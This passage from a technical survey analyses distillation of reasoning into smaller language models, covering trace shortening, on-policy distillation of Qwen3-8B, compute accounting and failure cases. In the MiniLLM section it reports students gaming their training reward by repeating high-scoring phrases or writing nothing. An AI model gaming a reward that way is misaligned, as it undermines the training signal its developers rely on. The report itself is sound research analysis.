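The original paper reports that students trained only on traces never reached the frontier for training compute, while the mixtures consistently did. This is hard to reconcile with open-ended accuracy rising all the way to 100% traces, because the most accurate student is always on the frontier, however much compute it used. The gain from the last quarter of the traces was presumably too small to count.

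A student whose training ends with reasoning traces probably still writes long answers, so the sequential method mainly saves training compute. Mixing from the start could also save inference compute. With 25 to 50% traces, the students clearly beat short-answer students at math while keeping their answers concise. Above 50%, they switched abruptly to long reasoning. Accuracy also varied more from one mixture to the next, and Boizard and colleagues left stabilizing the method to later work. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) also found that students used inference compute more efficiently after training on a mixture of full traces and the teacher's final answers.

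### Shorter reasoning

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones, a difference Prucs and colleagues found in 97% of the models they tested. Stopping long answers early saves compute, but when Boizard and colleagues cut off generation at a fixed number of tokens, they also lost some answers that would have been correct. Accuracy fell so much that the students moved away from the frontier.

Another option is to shorten the teacher's traces before the student learns from them. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers. They then had two other models, Llama-3.3-70B and Ministral-3-14B, rewrite the traces to keep only the essential steps. The table shows the students' average accuracy on math, science, medical and general questions after training on traces from Qwen3.5-397B.

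| Student | Full traces | Shortened by Llama | Shortened by Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion | 53.2% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 71.5% | 66.5% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 86.6% | 83.4% | 81.7% |
| gpt-oss, 20 billion | 81.5% | 76.9% | 75.4% |

Full traces gave every student its highest overall accuracy. But across the study, rewriting the traces to be shorter reduced the training text to 12–30% of its original length and made the students' answers 3 to 19 times shorter. Cutting off the full traces at the same length usually worked less well for the smaller students, so the rewriting preserved useful steps.

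These results allow a rough comparison at equal inference compute. The 9-billion-parameter student is about 11 times the size of the smallest one, so the two use about the same compute per answer if the larger student's answers are a tenth as long, which is within the measured range. The larger student scored 81.7% with the shortest traces, and the smallest scored 53.2% with full traces. This supports choosing a larger student with short traces over a very small one with long traces, although the tests were mostly easier than AIME.

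Rewriting the traces also takes compute. By the usual rules of thumb, reading a token with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes about 2.6 times as much compute as training the 9-billion-parameter student on it. So for a single student of that size, rewriting takes more compute than it saves in training, and the benefit comes later, from shorter answers. With the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, reading the traces takes about half as much compute as training the student on them in full.

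A model can also learn to shorten its own reasoning without a larger teacher. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Starts, Better Ends*, instructed models to solve problems concisely, kept the correct solutions and fine-tuned the models on them without the instruction. They then trained each model on its own answers, with a copy of the model that still received the instruction as its teacher. The table compares this method, called BIRD, with the original models, both with and without the instruction.

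| Model | Method | MATH-500 | Tokens | AIME 2024 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 86.2% | 3,099 | 38.3% | 6,230 |
| Qwen3-8B | Instruction only | 89.2% | 2,045 | 50.0% | 5,210 |
| Qwen3-8B | BIRD | 92.0% | 1,115 | 58.3% | 4,067 |
| DeepSeek's 8-billion student | Original | 73.4% | 2,003 | 31.3% | 4,990 |
| DeepSeek's 8-billion student | Instruction only | 73.4% | 1,622 | 36.7% | 4,573 |
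| DeepSeek's 8-billion student | BIRD | 81.4% | 1,342 | 41.3% | 4,486 |

The savings in tokens are more convincing than the gains in accuracy. Dong and colleagues limited answers to 8,192 tokens, which lowers the scores of models that need more. DeepSeek had measured 89.1% on MATH-500 and 50.4% on AIME 2024 for its 8-billion-parameter student, well above the scores Dong and colleagues report even after BIRD. Much of the improvement in accuracy may therefore come from finishing more answers within the limit. The researchers also chose the training checkpoint with the best balance of accuracy and length on each test, which inflates the method's results.

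Savings of this size would change the earlier estimate. The 3-billion-parameter reasoning student would use no more compute than the 14-billion-parameter student if its answers were about a third shorter. BIRD shortened Qwen3-8B's answers by 64% on MATH-500 and 35% on AIME 2024. With the same reductions, the smaller student would use about half as much compute as the larger one on problems like those in MATH-500, and about the same amount on AIME problems. It is uncertain whether a student that small could shorten its answers this much without losing accuracy.

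A larger teacher can also encourage shorter answers. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation*, Ruan, Tang and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter teacher score each token of a 2-billion-parameter student's answers twice, once when told to think briefly and once when told to think at length. Training favored tokens that were more likely under the first instruction. On nine tests involving images, the student averaged 57.0% accuracy with about 910 tokens per answer, compared with 55.2% and 2,080 tokens for the strongest competing distillation method. On two tests where the original student's answers were already short, the trained student was slightly less accurate than the original.

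Shortening can also remove useful steps. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models trained by a teacher with extra information used fewer phrases that signal checking, backtracking or doubt, even after adjusting for the shorter answers. Hu and colleagues' student scored lower on AIME when it couldn't use such words, so a student that learns to drop them may do worse on hard problems even if its scores on easier tests don't fall.

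## Qwen3-8B: a teacher that scores the student's own answers

DeepSeek, the s1 team and the OpenThoughts team trained their students on text the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers instead, and the teacher scores every token. The best-known result comes from Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model Alibaba released in 2025. From the same partly trained version of this model, on-policy distillation reached a higher AIME 2024 score than reinforcement learning did, with a tenth of the GPU hours.

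Thinking Machines later repeated the experiment in a simpler form and reported that on-policy distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than more fine-tuning would have. Those figures cover only the last ten points on AIME. With the earlier fine-tuning included, the reduction is about fourfold. Pre-training the base model took more than a thousand times as much compute as both stages of distillation together.

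### How the teacher scores an answer

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes answers to a batch of questions, and the software records the probability that the student gave to each token it wrote.
2. The teacher reads each answer and computes its own probability for each of those tokens, given the text before it. The teacher writes nothing.
3. The software gives each token a reward based on the two probabilities.
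4. Training makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

The reward is the negative of the log-ratio between the student's probability and the teacher's:

reward = ln(teacher's probability) − ln(student's probability)

A token gets a negative reward if the student finds it more likely than the teacher does. Averaged over the student's own text, the reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence:

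reverse KL = average over the student's tokens of [ln(student's probability) − ln(teacher's probability)]

Raising the average reward therefore brings the student closer to the teacher. For example, a student might prefer "multiply" to "take" as the next word in the earlier sentence "To get the speed from the distance and the time, we".

| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
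|---|---|---|---|
| divide | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| take | 1% | 35% | +3.56 |
| multiply | 35% | 1% | −3.56 |

The average reward is 0.35 × (−3.56) + 0.01 × 3.56 = −1.21, so the reverse KL is 1.21.

The example also shows a weakness of scoring only the token that the student wrote. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that a negative reward discourages one token without identifying a better one. Penalizing "multiply" raises the logits of the other tokens in proportion to the student's current probabilities, so "divide" gets 64 times the boost of "take". The student gets the large reward for "take" only when it writes that word, about once in a hundred attempts. Comparing the full probabilities corrects all three tokens every time, but it requires the teacher to supply a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Alibaba matched the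 teacher's logits, while Thinking Machines scored only the tokens that the student wrote.

Thinking Machines illustrates the scores with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because the ice melts, but a 4-billion-parameter student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher gave its heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading steps. It barely penalized the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the preceding text.

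The teacher can score the student's text before the student finishes writing, and without a known right answer. Like distillation pre-training, the method needs the teacher's probabilities, so text copied from a closed chatbot isn't enough.

### Two papers from 2023

Two groups developed the method for language models at about the same time. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, started from the reverse KL over whole answers. An early token affects everything that follows, so their reward for each token also included the log-ratios of all later tokens. This is the mathematically correct way to reduce the divergence over whole answers, but it made training noisy, and some students raised their reward without answering well. Some repeated phrases that the teacher scored highly, and others learned to write nothing, because each additional token lowers the total reward on average.

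Gu and colleagues fixed these problems by mixing some of the teacher's probabilities into the student's sampling, dividing the later rewards by the number of remaining tokens, and computing the current token's part exactly over the whole vocabulary. With a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA teacher, their 7-billion-parameter student scored 76.4 in GPT-4's ratings on one set of instructions, compared with 73.7 for ordinary distillation and 79.0 for the teacher. They tested instruction following, not reasoning.

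Thinking Machines bases each reward only on the current token and found that including later tokens didn't help. It calls the reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the student's output is likely under the teacher. The repeated phrases in the *MiniLLM* experiments are a reason for caution, since text can be likely under the teacher and still be bad.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) used a simpler procedure in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. They treated each answer as fixed once the student had written it, then trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities at every position, as in ordinary distillation. Their teacher was a T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, and their students had 77 million to 800 million.

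On the GSM8K math problems, training only on the student's own solutions (on-policy training) worked better than training on a fixed set of worked solutions or on a mixture of the two. Averaged over the three student sizes, on-policy training produced 1.9 times the improvement over the starting student that the usual distillation methods did. All these models were weak at math, and even the teacher solved only 27.9% of the problems.

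Agarwal and colleagues also showed that the training text and the divergence can be chosen separately. On GSM8K, forward KL worked well with the student's own text, while reverse KL was much better for teaching a student to follow general instructions. They fine-tuned every student before on-policy training, because a teacher's feedback is of little use until the student can write adequate answers. Alibaba and Thinking Machines did the same, which affects the compute count.

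### Compounding error

A student trained on the teacher's text learns to continue text like the teacher's, but when it answers a question, it has to continue its own. If it makes a mistake the teacher wouldn't make, it has to continue from text unlike what it saw in training, which makes another mistake more likely.

Research on imitation learning, where a machine learns by copying an expert, had already described this problem. Suppose a student makes a first mistake with probability ε at each token of an answer with T tokens. If it never recovers, a mistake in a random place spoils half of the answer on average, so the expected number of bad tokens is about

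ε × T × T/2 = εT²/2

If the student recovers immediately every time, the number of bad tokens is only εT. With one mistake per 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would have about 5 bad tokens without recovery and 0.01 with it. A 10,000-token answer would have nearly 500 without recovery and 0.1 with it. If the student never recovers, an answer ten times as long has about a hundred times as many bad tokens, so the problem could be serious for long reasoning traces.

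DAgger, which Stéphane Ross and colleagues proposed in 2010, reduces this growth by asking the expert what to do in the situations that the learner gets into. Song and Zheng point out that this works only if the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes and the learner copies the expert well in those situations. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text.

The formula describes the worst case, and reasoning models usually do better. R1's traces contain mistakes that R1 later corrected, so DeepSeek's students learned some error recovery from the teacher's text alone. But they were trained on R1's mistakes, and a much smaller model will make different ones.

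### One grade or thousands of scores

On-policy distillation also gives the student more feedback than reinforcement learning, because the teacher's scores give some information about every token. In reinforcement learning, a grade of right or wrong gives at most one bit of information per attempt, and it gives that much only if both outcomes are equally likely. If the model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, each grade gives 0.08 bits on average.

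Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) estimates how little information a model needs to absorb in reinforcement learning, counting at most one bit per answer. One of its experiments used about 10,000 math problems with 32 answers each, or at most 320,000 bits. By the same count, R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers supplied at most 5.3 million bits. Because each answer contains thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning provides roughly a thousand times less information per token than supervised learning.

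Experiments by Thinking Machines fit this estimate. The company trained models with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. In reinforcement learning, the smallest version, which added about 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter model, did as well as training the whole model. In supervised fine-tuning, small versions did worse than full training once the dataset became too large for them.

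More information doesn't guarantee a better model, though. Many of the teacher's scores concern wording, and a single bit about whether the answer is right may matter more than hundreds of bits about style. Reinforcement learning also works much better than a simple count of bits would suggest, which the July 2026 post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* describes as a puzzle. The count helps explain why on-policy distillation can learn faster than reinforcement learning, but it can't predict how much faster. Measuring the difference requires starting both methods from the same model.

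### Alibaba's comparison

Alibaba published such a comparison in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (May 2025). Its largest Qwen3 models went through four stages after pre-training: fine-tuning on long reasoning traces, reinforcement learning on math and programming, fine-tuning to combine long reasoning with short answers, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of general tasks. For the six smaller models, Alibaba replaced these stages with what it calls strong-to-weak distillation.

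In the first part, which is off-policy, the student fine-tunes on answers that the teachers wrote with and without reasoning. In the second part, the student writes answers in either mode, and training brings its logits closer to those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B, the two largest models in the family.

To test the second part, Alibaba continued training an 8-billion-parameter student in two ways after the off-policy stage, using only math and programming questions.

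| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 42.8% | 55.6% | 42.0% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 61.3% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Alibaba averaged 64 attempts at each AIME problem, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain gaps of 7 and 10 points. The 2-point gap on GPQA Diamond could be chance. The report gives one result for each method and doesn't show whether reinforcement learning was still improving when training stopped. The comparison also depends on how good Alibaba's reinforcement learning was. DeepSeek's comparison had the same limitation, and DAPO later improved on DeepSeek's reinforcement learning.

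Alibaba also reports pass@64 for both years of AIME.

| Training | AIME 2024, pass@64 | AIME 2025, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Then on-policy distillation | 93.3% | 86.7% |

*Qwen3 Technical Report* concludes that the teacher expanded the range of solutions the student could explore, while reinforcement learning didn't. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' argument that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it can already solve. But the whole gain is one more problem solved out of each year's 30, which is very little evidence for a claim about what a model can learn.

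### Who trained the teacher

The 1,800 GPU hours don't include training the larger teacher model. On-policy distillation reused the results of that model's reinforcement learning. Alibaba doesn't report how much compute that reinforcement learning took, but a rough estimate is possible if every model needs the same number of tokens for it. The six small models use about 31 billion parameters per token in total, almost the same as Qwen3-32B alone. Reinforcement learning on all six would then take about as much compute as on that one teacher, so training the teacher only to make the students would save almost no compute.

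Alibaba wanted to release the large models anyway, so distillation did save it compute. That saving can disappear when a developer has to train teachers specifically for distillation. Song and Zheng describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained separate expert models with reinforcement learning and then combined them into one student. The distillation stage used less than a fifth as much compute as the reinforcement learning it was compared with. With the experts' training included, the whole process used 1.14 to 1.19 times as much.

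The released Qwen3-8B scored 76.0% on AIME 2024, slightly higher than DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student at 72.6%. Even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 73.8%, although it trailed DeepSeek's student on GPQA Diamond, 55.9% to 62.1%. These results are good for models a quarter and an eighth of the size, but they aren't due to distillation alone. Alibaba reports that, before any distillation, Qwen3's base models perform about as well as Qwen2.5 base models nearly twice their size.

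### The Thinking Machines replication

In October 2025, Thinking Machines tried the method on Qwen3-8B-Base, the base model from which Alibaba made Qwen3-8B. It first fine-tuned the student on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts3, the dataset of QwQ-32B's reasoning traces, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% in about 150 steps. The student wrote four answers to each of about 77,000 prompts, roughly 300,000 in all.

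For comparison, Thinking Machines estimated how much more fine-tuning would have been needed to reach the same score.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Teacher's FLOPs | Student's FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage: 400,000 prompts | 60% | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| More fine-tuning, to 2 million prompts | about 70%, extrapolated | 3.4 × 10²¹ | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| On-policy distillation | 70% | 8.4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.2 × 10¹⁹ |

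In the last row, the teacher and student use almost the same compute. The teacher does less work per token, since it only scores tokens that the student generates and trains on, but Thinking Machines assumed it has four times as many parameters. The totals imply answers of about 4,000 tokens, much shorter than the traces in OpenThoughts3, which explains part of the saving.

The smaller of the two claimed savings assumes that the fine-tuning dataset already exists, so it counts only the student's compute for fine-tuning but both models' compute for on-policy distillation:

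1.5 × 10²¹ / (8.4 × 10¹⁹ + 8.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 9

The larger one also counts the compute that the teacher would need to write the additional fine-tuning data:

(3.4 × 10²¹ + 1.5 × 10²¹) / (8.4 × 10¹⁹ + 8.2 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 30

Thinking Machines also estimates an 18-fold saving in GPU hours, approximately, for an existing dataset. This is close to the first formula's result without the teacher's share, because a teacher can score a finished text very quickly.

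All these figures count only the compute used after the student already scores 60%. Both routes share the fine-tuning stage that gets it there, which took about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or seven times as much as the on-policy stage. With that stage included, fine-tuning alone takes 6.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs and fine-tuning followed by on-policy distillation takes 1.4 × 10²¹, so the saving falls from 30-fold to 4.4-fold. If the dataset already exists, the saving falls from 9-fold to 3.4-fold.

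This calculation treats the fine-tuning row as additional training. Thinking Machines labels the row 2 million prompts, but the figures in it are four times those for 400,000, so they appear to cover only the extra 1.6 million. If the row covers all 2 million, the saving is 3.5-fold. In both cases, on-policy distillation is the better way to gain the last ten points, but the first 60 took most of the compute.

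### An extrapolated baseline and a teacher of the same size

Thinking Machines estimated the 2 million prompts by extrapolating from its smaller runs, in which each doubling of the data added roughly the same number of points. Going from 60% to 70% with five times the data means about 4.3 points per doubling. If each doubling added 5 points instead, the student would need 1.6 million prompts and the 9-fold saving would shrink to about 7-fold. At 3.5 points, it would need 2.9 million and the saving would grow to about 14-fold. The trend could also flatten before 70%.

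The estimate is plausible, since OpenThinker3-7B reached 69.0% from an older base model after five passes over 1.2 million examples. The comparison with reinforcement learning is weaker because Thinking Machines didn't run reinforcement learning on this student. It used Alibaba's figure of 17,920 GPU hours and judged that to be similar to the compute needed for fine-tuning on 2 million prompts.

Thinking Machines calculated the compute for a 32-billion-parameter teacher, Qwen3-32B, but according to a footnote in the post, it actually used Qwen3-8B, which worked slightly better. Scoring with the smaller teacher takes a quarter of the compute in the table, so the calculation overstates the compute that the on-policy stage used.

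But Qwen3-8B is the same size as the student, and Alibaba had trained it from the same base model. The student therefore gained part of an ability that Alibaba had already trained into an identical network, and its 70% is below the 76.0% that Alibaba measured for the teacher. A developer who has Qwen3-8B could use it instead of training the student. The experiment is good evidence that the training method is efficient, but it doesn't show a small student learning from a much larger teacher. Alibaba's own comparison is better evidence of that.

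### The base model's pre-training

The student also started with everything that Qwen3-8B-Base had learned in pre-training. Qwen's description of the base model gives its size as 8.2 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained the family on about 36 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, pre-training took

6 × 8.2 × 10⁹ × 36 × 10¹² ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

| Stage | FLOPs | Share of pre-training |
|---|---|---|
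| Pre-training on 36 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 100% |
| Part of pre-training that emphasized reasoning, 5 trillion tokens | 2.5 × 10²³ | 14% |
| Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts, including writing the answers | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 0.07% |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.01% |

Pre-training took more than 1,200 times as much compute as the two distillation stages together, and more than 10,000 times as much as the on-policy stage. Using on-policy distillation instead of more fine-tuning saves about 0.3% of the total compute, including pre-training. Pre-training a 32-billion-parameter teacher on the same text would add 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

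Leaving out pre-training doesn't favor any of the three ways of improving the student, since all of them need the same base. Without that base, 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or even 1.4 × 10²¹, wouldn't be enough to produce a model that scores 70% on AIME. That much compute would pre-train an 8-billion-parameter model on only about 3 billion to 30 billion tokens, too few for it to write solutions worth scoring.

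Pre-training had also prepared this base model for reasoning. In its second stage, Alibaba raised the share of science, programming, reasoning and synthetic text. Some of the synthetic text came from Alibaba's earlier math and programming models, so the student had learned some of its math from other models before distillation began. The second stage of pre-training alone took about 175 times as much compute as the two distillation stages combined.

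The rest of the Qwen3 family shows that a strong teacher and an efficient method can't make up for a student that is too weak. Alibaba made all the small models with strong-to-weak distillation, but on AIME 2024 the 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 10.7%, the 1.7-billion one 48.3% and the 4-billion one 73.8%. These models differ in size, not in the amount of pre-training text.

In a separate experiment, Thinking Machines used fine-tuning to add knowledge to a model and distillation to restore a behavior. The company wanted an assistant with knowledge of its internal documents, so it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. The model then lost some of the instruction-following ability that Alibaba had trained into it. On-policy distillation, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher, restored most of that ability.

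| Model | Questions about company documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same after on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

The teacher had never seen the documents, so it couldn't have taught the student any facts from them. The student's score on those questions still rose from 36% to 41%, which suggests it became better at using what it had already learned. Similarly, a short final stage of training with a teacher can improve how a student uses its mathematical knowledge, provided that earlier training supplied that knowledge.

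### Discovering a strategy and copying it

Thinking Machines also measured how much easier it is to copy the results of reinforcement learning than to produce them. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base by reinforcement learning on a large set of math problems, without fine-tuning it first, then distilled the trained model back into the original base. Reinforcement learning had taken about 70 steps to reach its final AIME score, and the student matched that score in fewer than 10.

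The number of steps fell by a factor of 7 to 10, and compute fell by an estimated factor of 50 to 100. Distillation needed fewer answers per step because each one provides more information. It could also use shorter answers, because a teacher can score the beginning of an answer just as well as a complete one. In reinforcement learning, an answer that reaches the length limit before giving a result receives no reward, so the model has to train at nearly the full length.

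Thinking Machines interprets reinforcement learning as mainly a search, in which the model uses most of its compute to write many answers and occasionally finds a better strategy by chance. A student that copies the final strategy can skip the intermediate ones. DeepSeek also spent far more GPU hours training R1-Zero and R1 than creating the dataset its students learned from.

Distillation saves compute only after a teacher has been trained with reinforcement learning. If distillation takes one-fiftieth of the compute of reinforcement learning, training the teacher and one student takes 1.02 times as much compute as reinforcement learning alone. Training the teacher and ten students takes 1.2 times as much, compared with ten times for running reinforcement learning on each student separately.

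The factor of 50 to 100 is probably close to the best case. The teacher and student started from identical parameters, so the student was already capable of learning everything the teacher did. Thinking Machines needed much larger batches when it used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, whose behavior was further from the student's. It also expects pre-training to be very difficult to shorten this way, because a model has to absorb far more information. Apple's results fit that expectation, since distillation made pre-training at most about three times as efficient, even without counting the teacher's training.

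In a final variation, Thinking Machines trained the base model on a single calculus question, which asked for a limit. The student wrote 256 answers in each of 20 steps, 5,120 in all, and roughly matched the teacher's AIME score. In reinforcement learning, repeating one question often just leads a model to memorize the answer. One calculus problem can't teach the geometry, combinatorics and number theory that AIME requires, so the student must have learned those subjects in pre-training and copied a better way of working through problems from the teacher.

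## When on-policy distillation fails, and whether sampling from the student matters

Alibaba and Thinking Machines both got good results when a teacher scored the student's own answers, but studies from 2026 show that the method is less dependable. A teacher that is much better at math can fail to improve the student, or even make it worse. Changing only whose text the student trains on often makes little difference, so much of the benefit seems to come from the teacher's detailed feedback, which doesn't always require fresh answers from the student.

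### Stronger teachers that don't help

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student to teach its 1.5-billion-parameter one. The smaller model didn't improve, even though its teacher was much better at math. It improved a lot with JustRL-1.5B as its teacher, closing more than 80% of the gap between them. JustRL-1.5B is the same 1.5-billion-parameter student after further reinforcement learning, and it is slightly worse at math than the 7-billion-parameter model.

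Li and colleagues propose two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed. The first is that the teacher must have learned something that the student's training didn't include. DeepSeek fine-tuned both of its students on the same 800,000 samples, so the larger one, with 7 billion parameters, had little new to teach the smaller. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a version of the larger model with additional reinforcement learning, was a much better teacher.

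The other condition is that the teacher and student reason in similar ways. Li and colleagues measure this by overlap, the share of the student's 16 most likely next tokens that are also among the teacher's 16. They compared two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar test scores, Qwen3-4B with reasoning off and Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning. The student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, learned more from the second, which had the higher overlap at the start.

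In a reverse test, JustRL-1.5B was the student. It lost all its gains from reinforcement learning when its teacher was its own earlier version, from before that training. Its performance fell to the same level with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. On-policy distillation makes a student imitate its teacher's way of solving problems, even if the student's own way is better.

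A developer can measure overlap before training but has no comparable measure of new knowledge. Li and colleagues judge it from how each model was trained.

A badly matched teacher can also make the student worse. In *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026) paired DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student with Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, a model from a different family. The teacher averaged 64.5% on six math tests, but the student's average fell from 44.4% to 35.1%. With Skywork-OR1-Math-7B as the teacher, the student's average rose to 54.4% instead.

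Ko and colleagues trace the damage to a few student-generated tokens to which the teacher assigned extremely low probability. Early in training, the 1% of tokens with the most negative rewards accounted for about 96% of the estimated strength of the updates. Limiting those rewards, and later training only on tokens where the student's predictions were uncertain, raised the score with the Phi teacher to 47.0%.

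### What changes in the student, and two remedies

In a successful run, the overlap rose from about 72% to 91%. The shared tokens carried 97 to 99% of the probability in both models, and training on those tokens alone worked nearly as well as training on all of the student's top 16. On-policy distillation therefore mainly shifts probability among tokens that are already likely under both models. In the failed run with the 7-billion-parameter teacher, the overlap barely changed.

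The failed teacher still assigned a higher average reward to a correct answer than to an incorrect one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the successful teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that the corrections at different tokens partly cancel out, but they haven't tested this.

One remedy is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's text before on-policy distillation. Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 answers from Qwen3-4B, and the 1.7-billion-parameter student performed substantially better than with on-policy distillation alone. The comparison isn't compute-matched, because the student that skipped fine-tuning got no extra training in its place. Alibaba and Thinking Machines also started with this kind of fine-tuning, which may be one reason their on-policy stages worked so well.

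The other remedy is to use prompts like those in the teacher's training. Changing only the instructions around each problem to match the teacher's improved the student. Using problems from the teacher's reinforcement learning also helped, but it made the student's output less varied, so Li and colleagues recommend mixing in other problems.

Neither remedy solves the problem of long answers. In their experiments, limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens per answer worked best, while training with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable late in the run. In the 15,000-token run, the instability began at the ends of the answers and spread toward the beginning.

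A likely reason is that the teacher becomes less useful as the student's text moves further from what the teacher would write. Li and colleagues had the teacher finish answers that the student had started. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than when the student continued on its own, but when it took over after 16,000 tokens, accuracy was only 2 points higher. They used only answers longer than 16,000 tokens, many of which had probably gone wrong early, so the decline may be smaller for typical answers.

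### Changing only whose text the student trains on

On-policy and off-policy methods usually differ in more than the source of the text. In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) separated three choices: the source of the text, whether the loss is forward or reverse KL, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Their main students had 1 billion parameters and their teachers 8 billion, all from Meta's Llama 3 family. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They first trained a separate teacher for each task so that it had task-specific skill to pass on to the student.

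The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. The choice of loss mattered more. Forward KL gave 71 to 73% in every combination, while reverse KL ranged from 35 to 72%.

The earlier sentence "To get the speed from the distance and the time, we" shows why. The last two columns give the direction and strength with which each loss moves a token's logit:

forward KL: teacher's probability − student's probability

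reverse KL: student's probability × [reverse KL − ln(student's probability / teacher's probability)]

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| divide | 64% | 64% | 0 | +0.77 |
| take | 1% | 35% | +0.34 | +0.05 |
| multiply | 35% | 1% | −0.34 | −0.82 |

Forward KL corrects "take" and "multiply" and leaves "divide" alone. Reverse KL strongly discourages "multiply" but at first moves most of that token's probability to "divide", because it has little effect on tokens that the student rarely picks. Its corrections can also become extremely large when the teacher gives a token almost no probability. Reverse KL therefore depends more on the text, and in these experiments it worked better with text close to the student's own. On an easy version of Countdown, forward KL kept accuracy above 80% with texts ranging from very teacher-like to very student-like.

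On-policy training also didn't protect the student's other abilities, contrary to a common argument for it. At the lower learning rate, average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At a rate five times as high, they fell by 11 to 14 points, whether or not the student had written the training text.

On-policy text did help students solve harder problems than they had trained on. In a four-number version of Countdown, students trained on their own text scored 10 to 15% higher with either loss. This lead didn't reliably last through later reinforcement learning, after which students trained on the teacher's text had the best results. On-policy training with reverse KL also avoided copying an irrelevant habit. When Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish, these students mostly kept answering in English, while the others switched almost completely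 to Spanish.

The main argument for on-policy distillation is that small mistakes build up over a long answer. Piskorz and colleagues' main tasks hardly tested this, because the teachers' answers averaged only 94 to 135 tokens. In an additional experiment with math answers averaging 622 tokens, on-policy training with reverse KL gave the best MATH-500 score. But the students all scored between 53.3% and 59.0%, and each version was run only once.

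### Why the Qwen3-8B savings can still be real

These results seem to conflict with the large savings reported for Qwen3-8B, but the comparisons measured different things.

| Comparison | Alternative to on-policy distillation | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Reinforcement learning | Feedback on every token or one grade per answer |
| Thinking Machines | More fine-tuning on QwQ-32B's text | The text, teacher, loss and answer length |
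| Piskorz and colleagues | Distillation on the teacher's text | Only whose text |

In Alibaba's comparison, the student generated its own answers under both methods, so sampling from the student can't explain the tenfold reduction in GPU hours. The more detailed feedback is the likely cause. Thinking Machines changed several things at once, so we can't tell from its result which change reduced the compute.

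*Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning on a teacher's traces with on-policy distillation at similar compute. All the students started from Qwen3-8B-Base, without the fine-tuning that Thinking Machines had done first. One was fine-tuned on 192,000 traces from QwQ-32B, and the others learned on-policy from Qwen3-8B. The hours are for a machine with eight A100 chips, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test.

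| Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro | FLOPs | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on QwQ-32B's text | 91.3% | 41.7% | 42.2% | 55.4% | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 56.7 |
| On-policy, full answers | 87.4% | 44.2% | 48.8% | 66.5% | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 148.3 |
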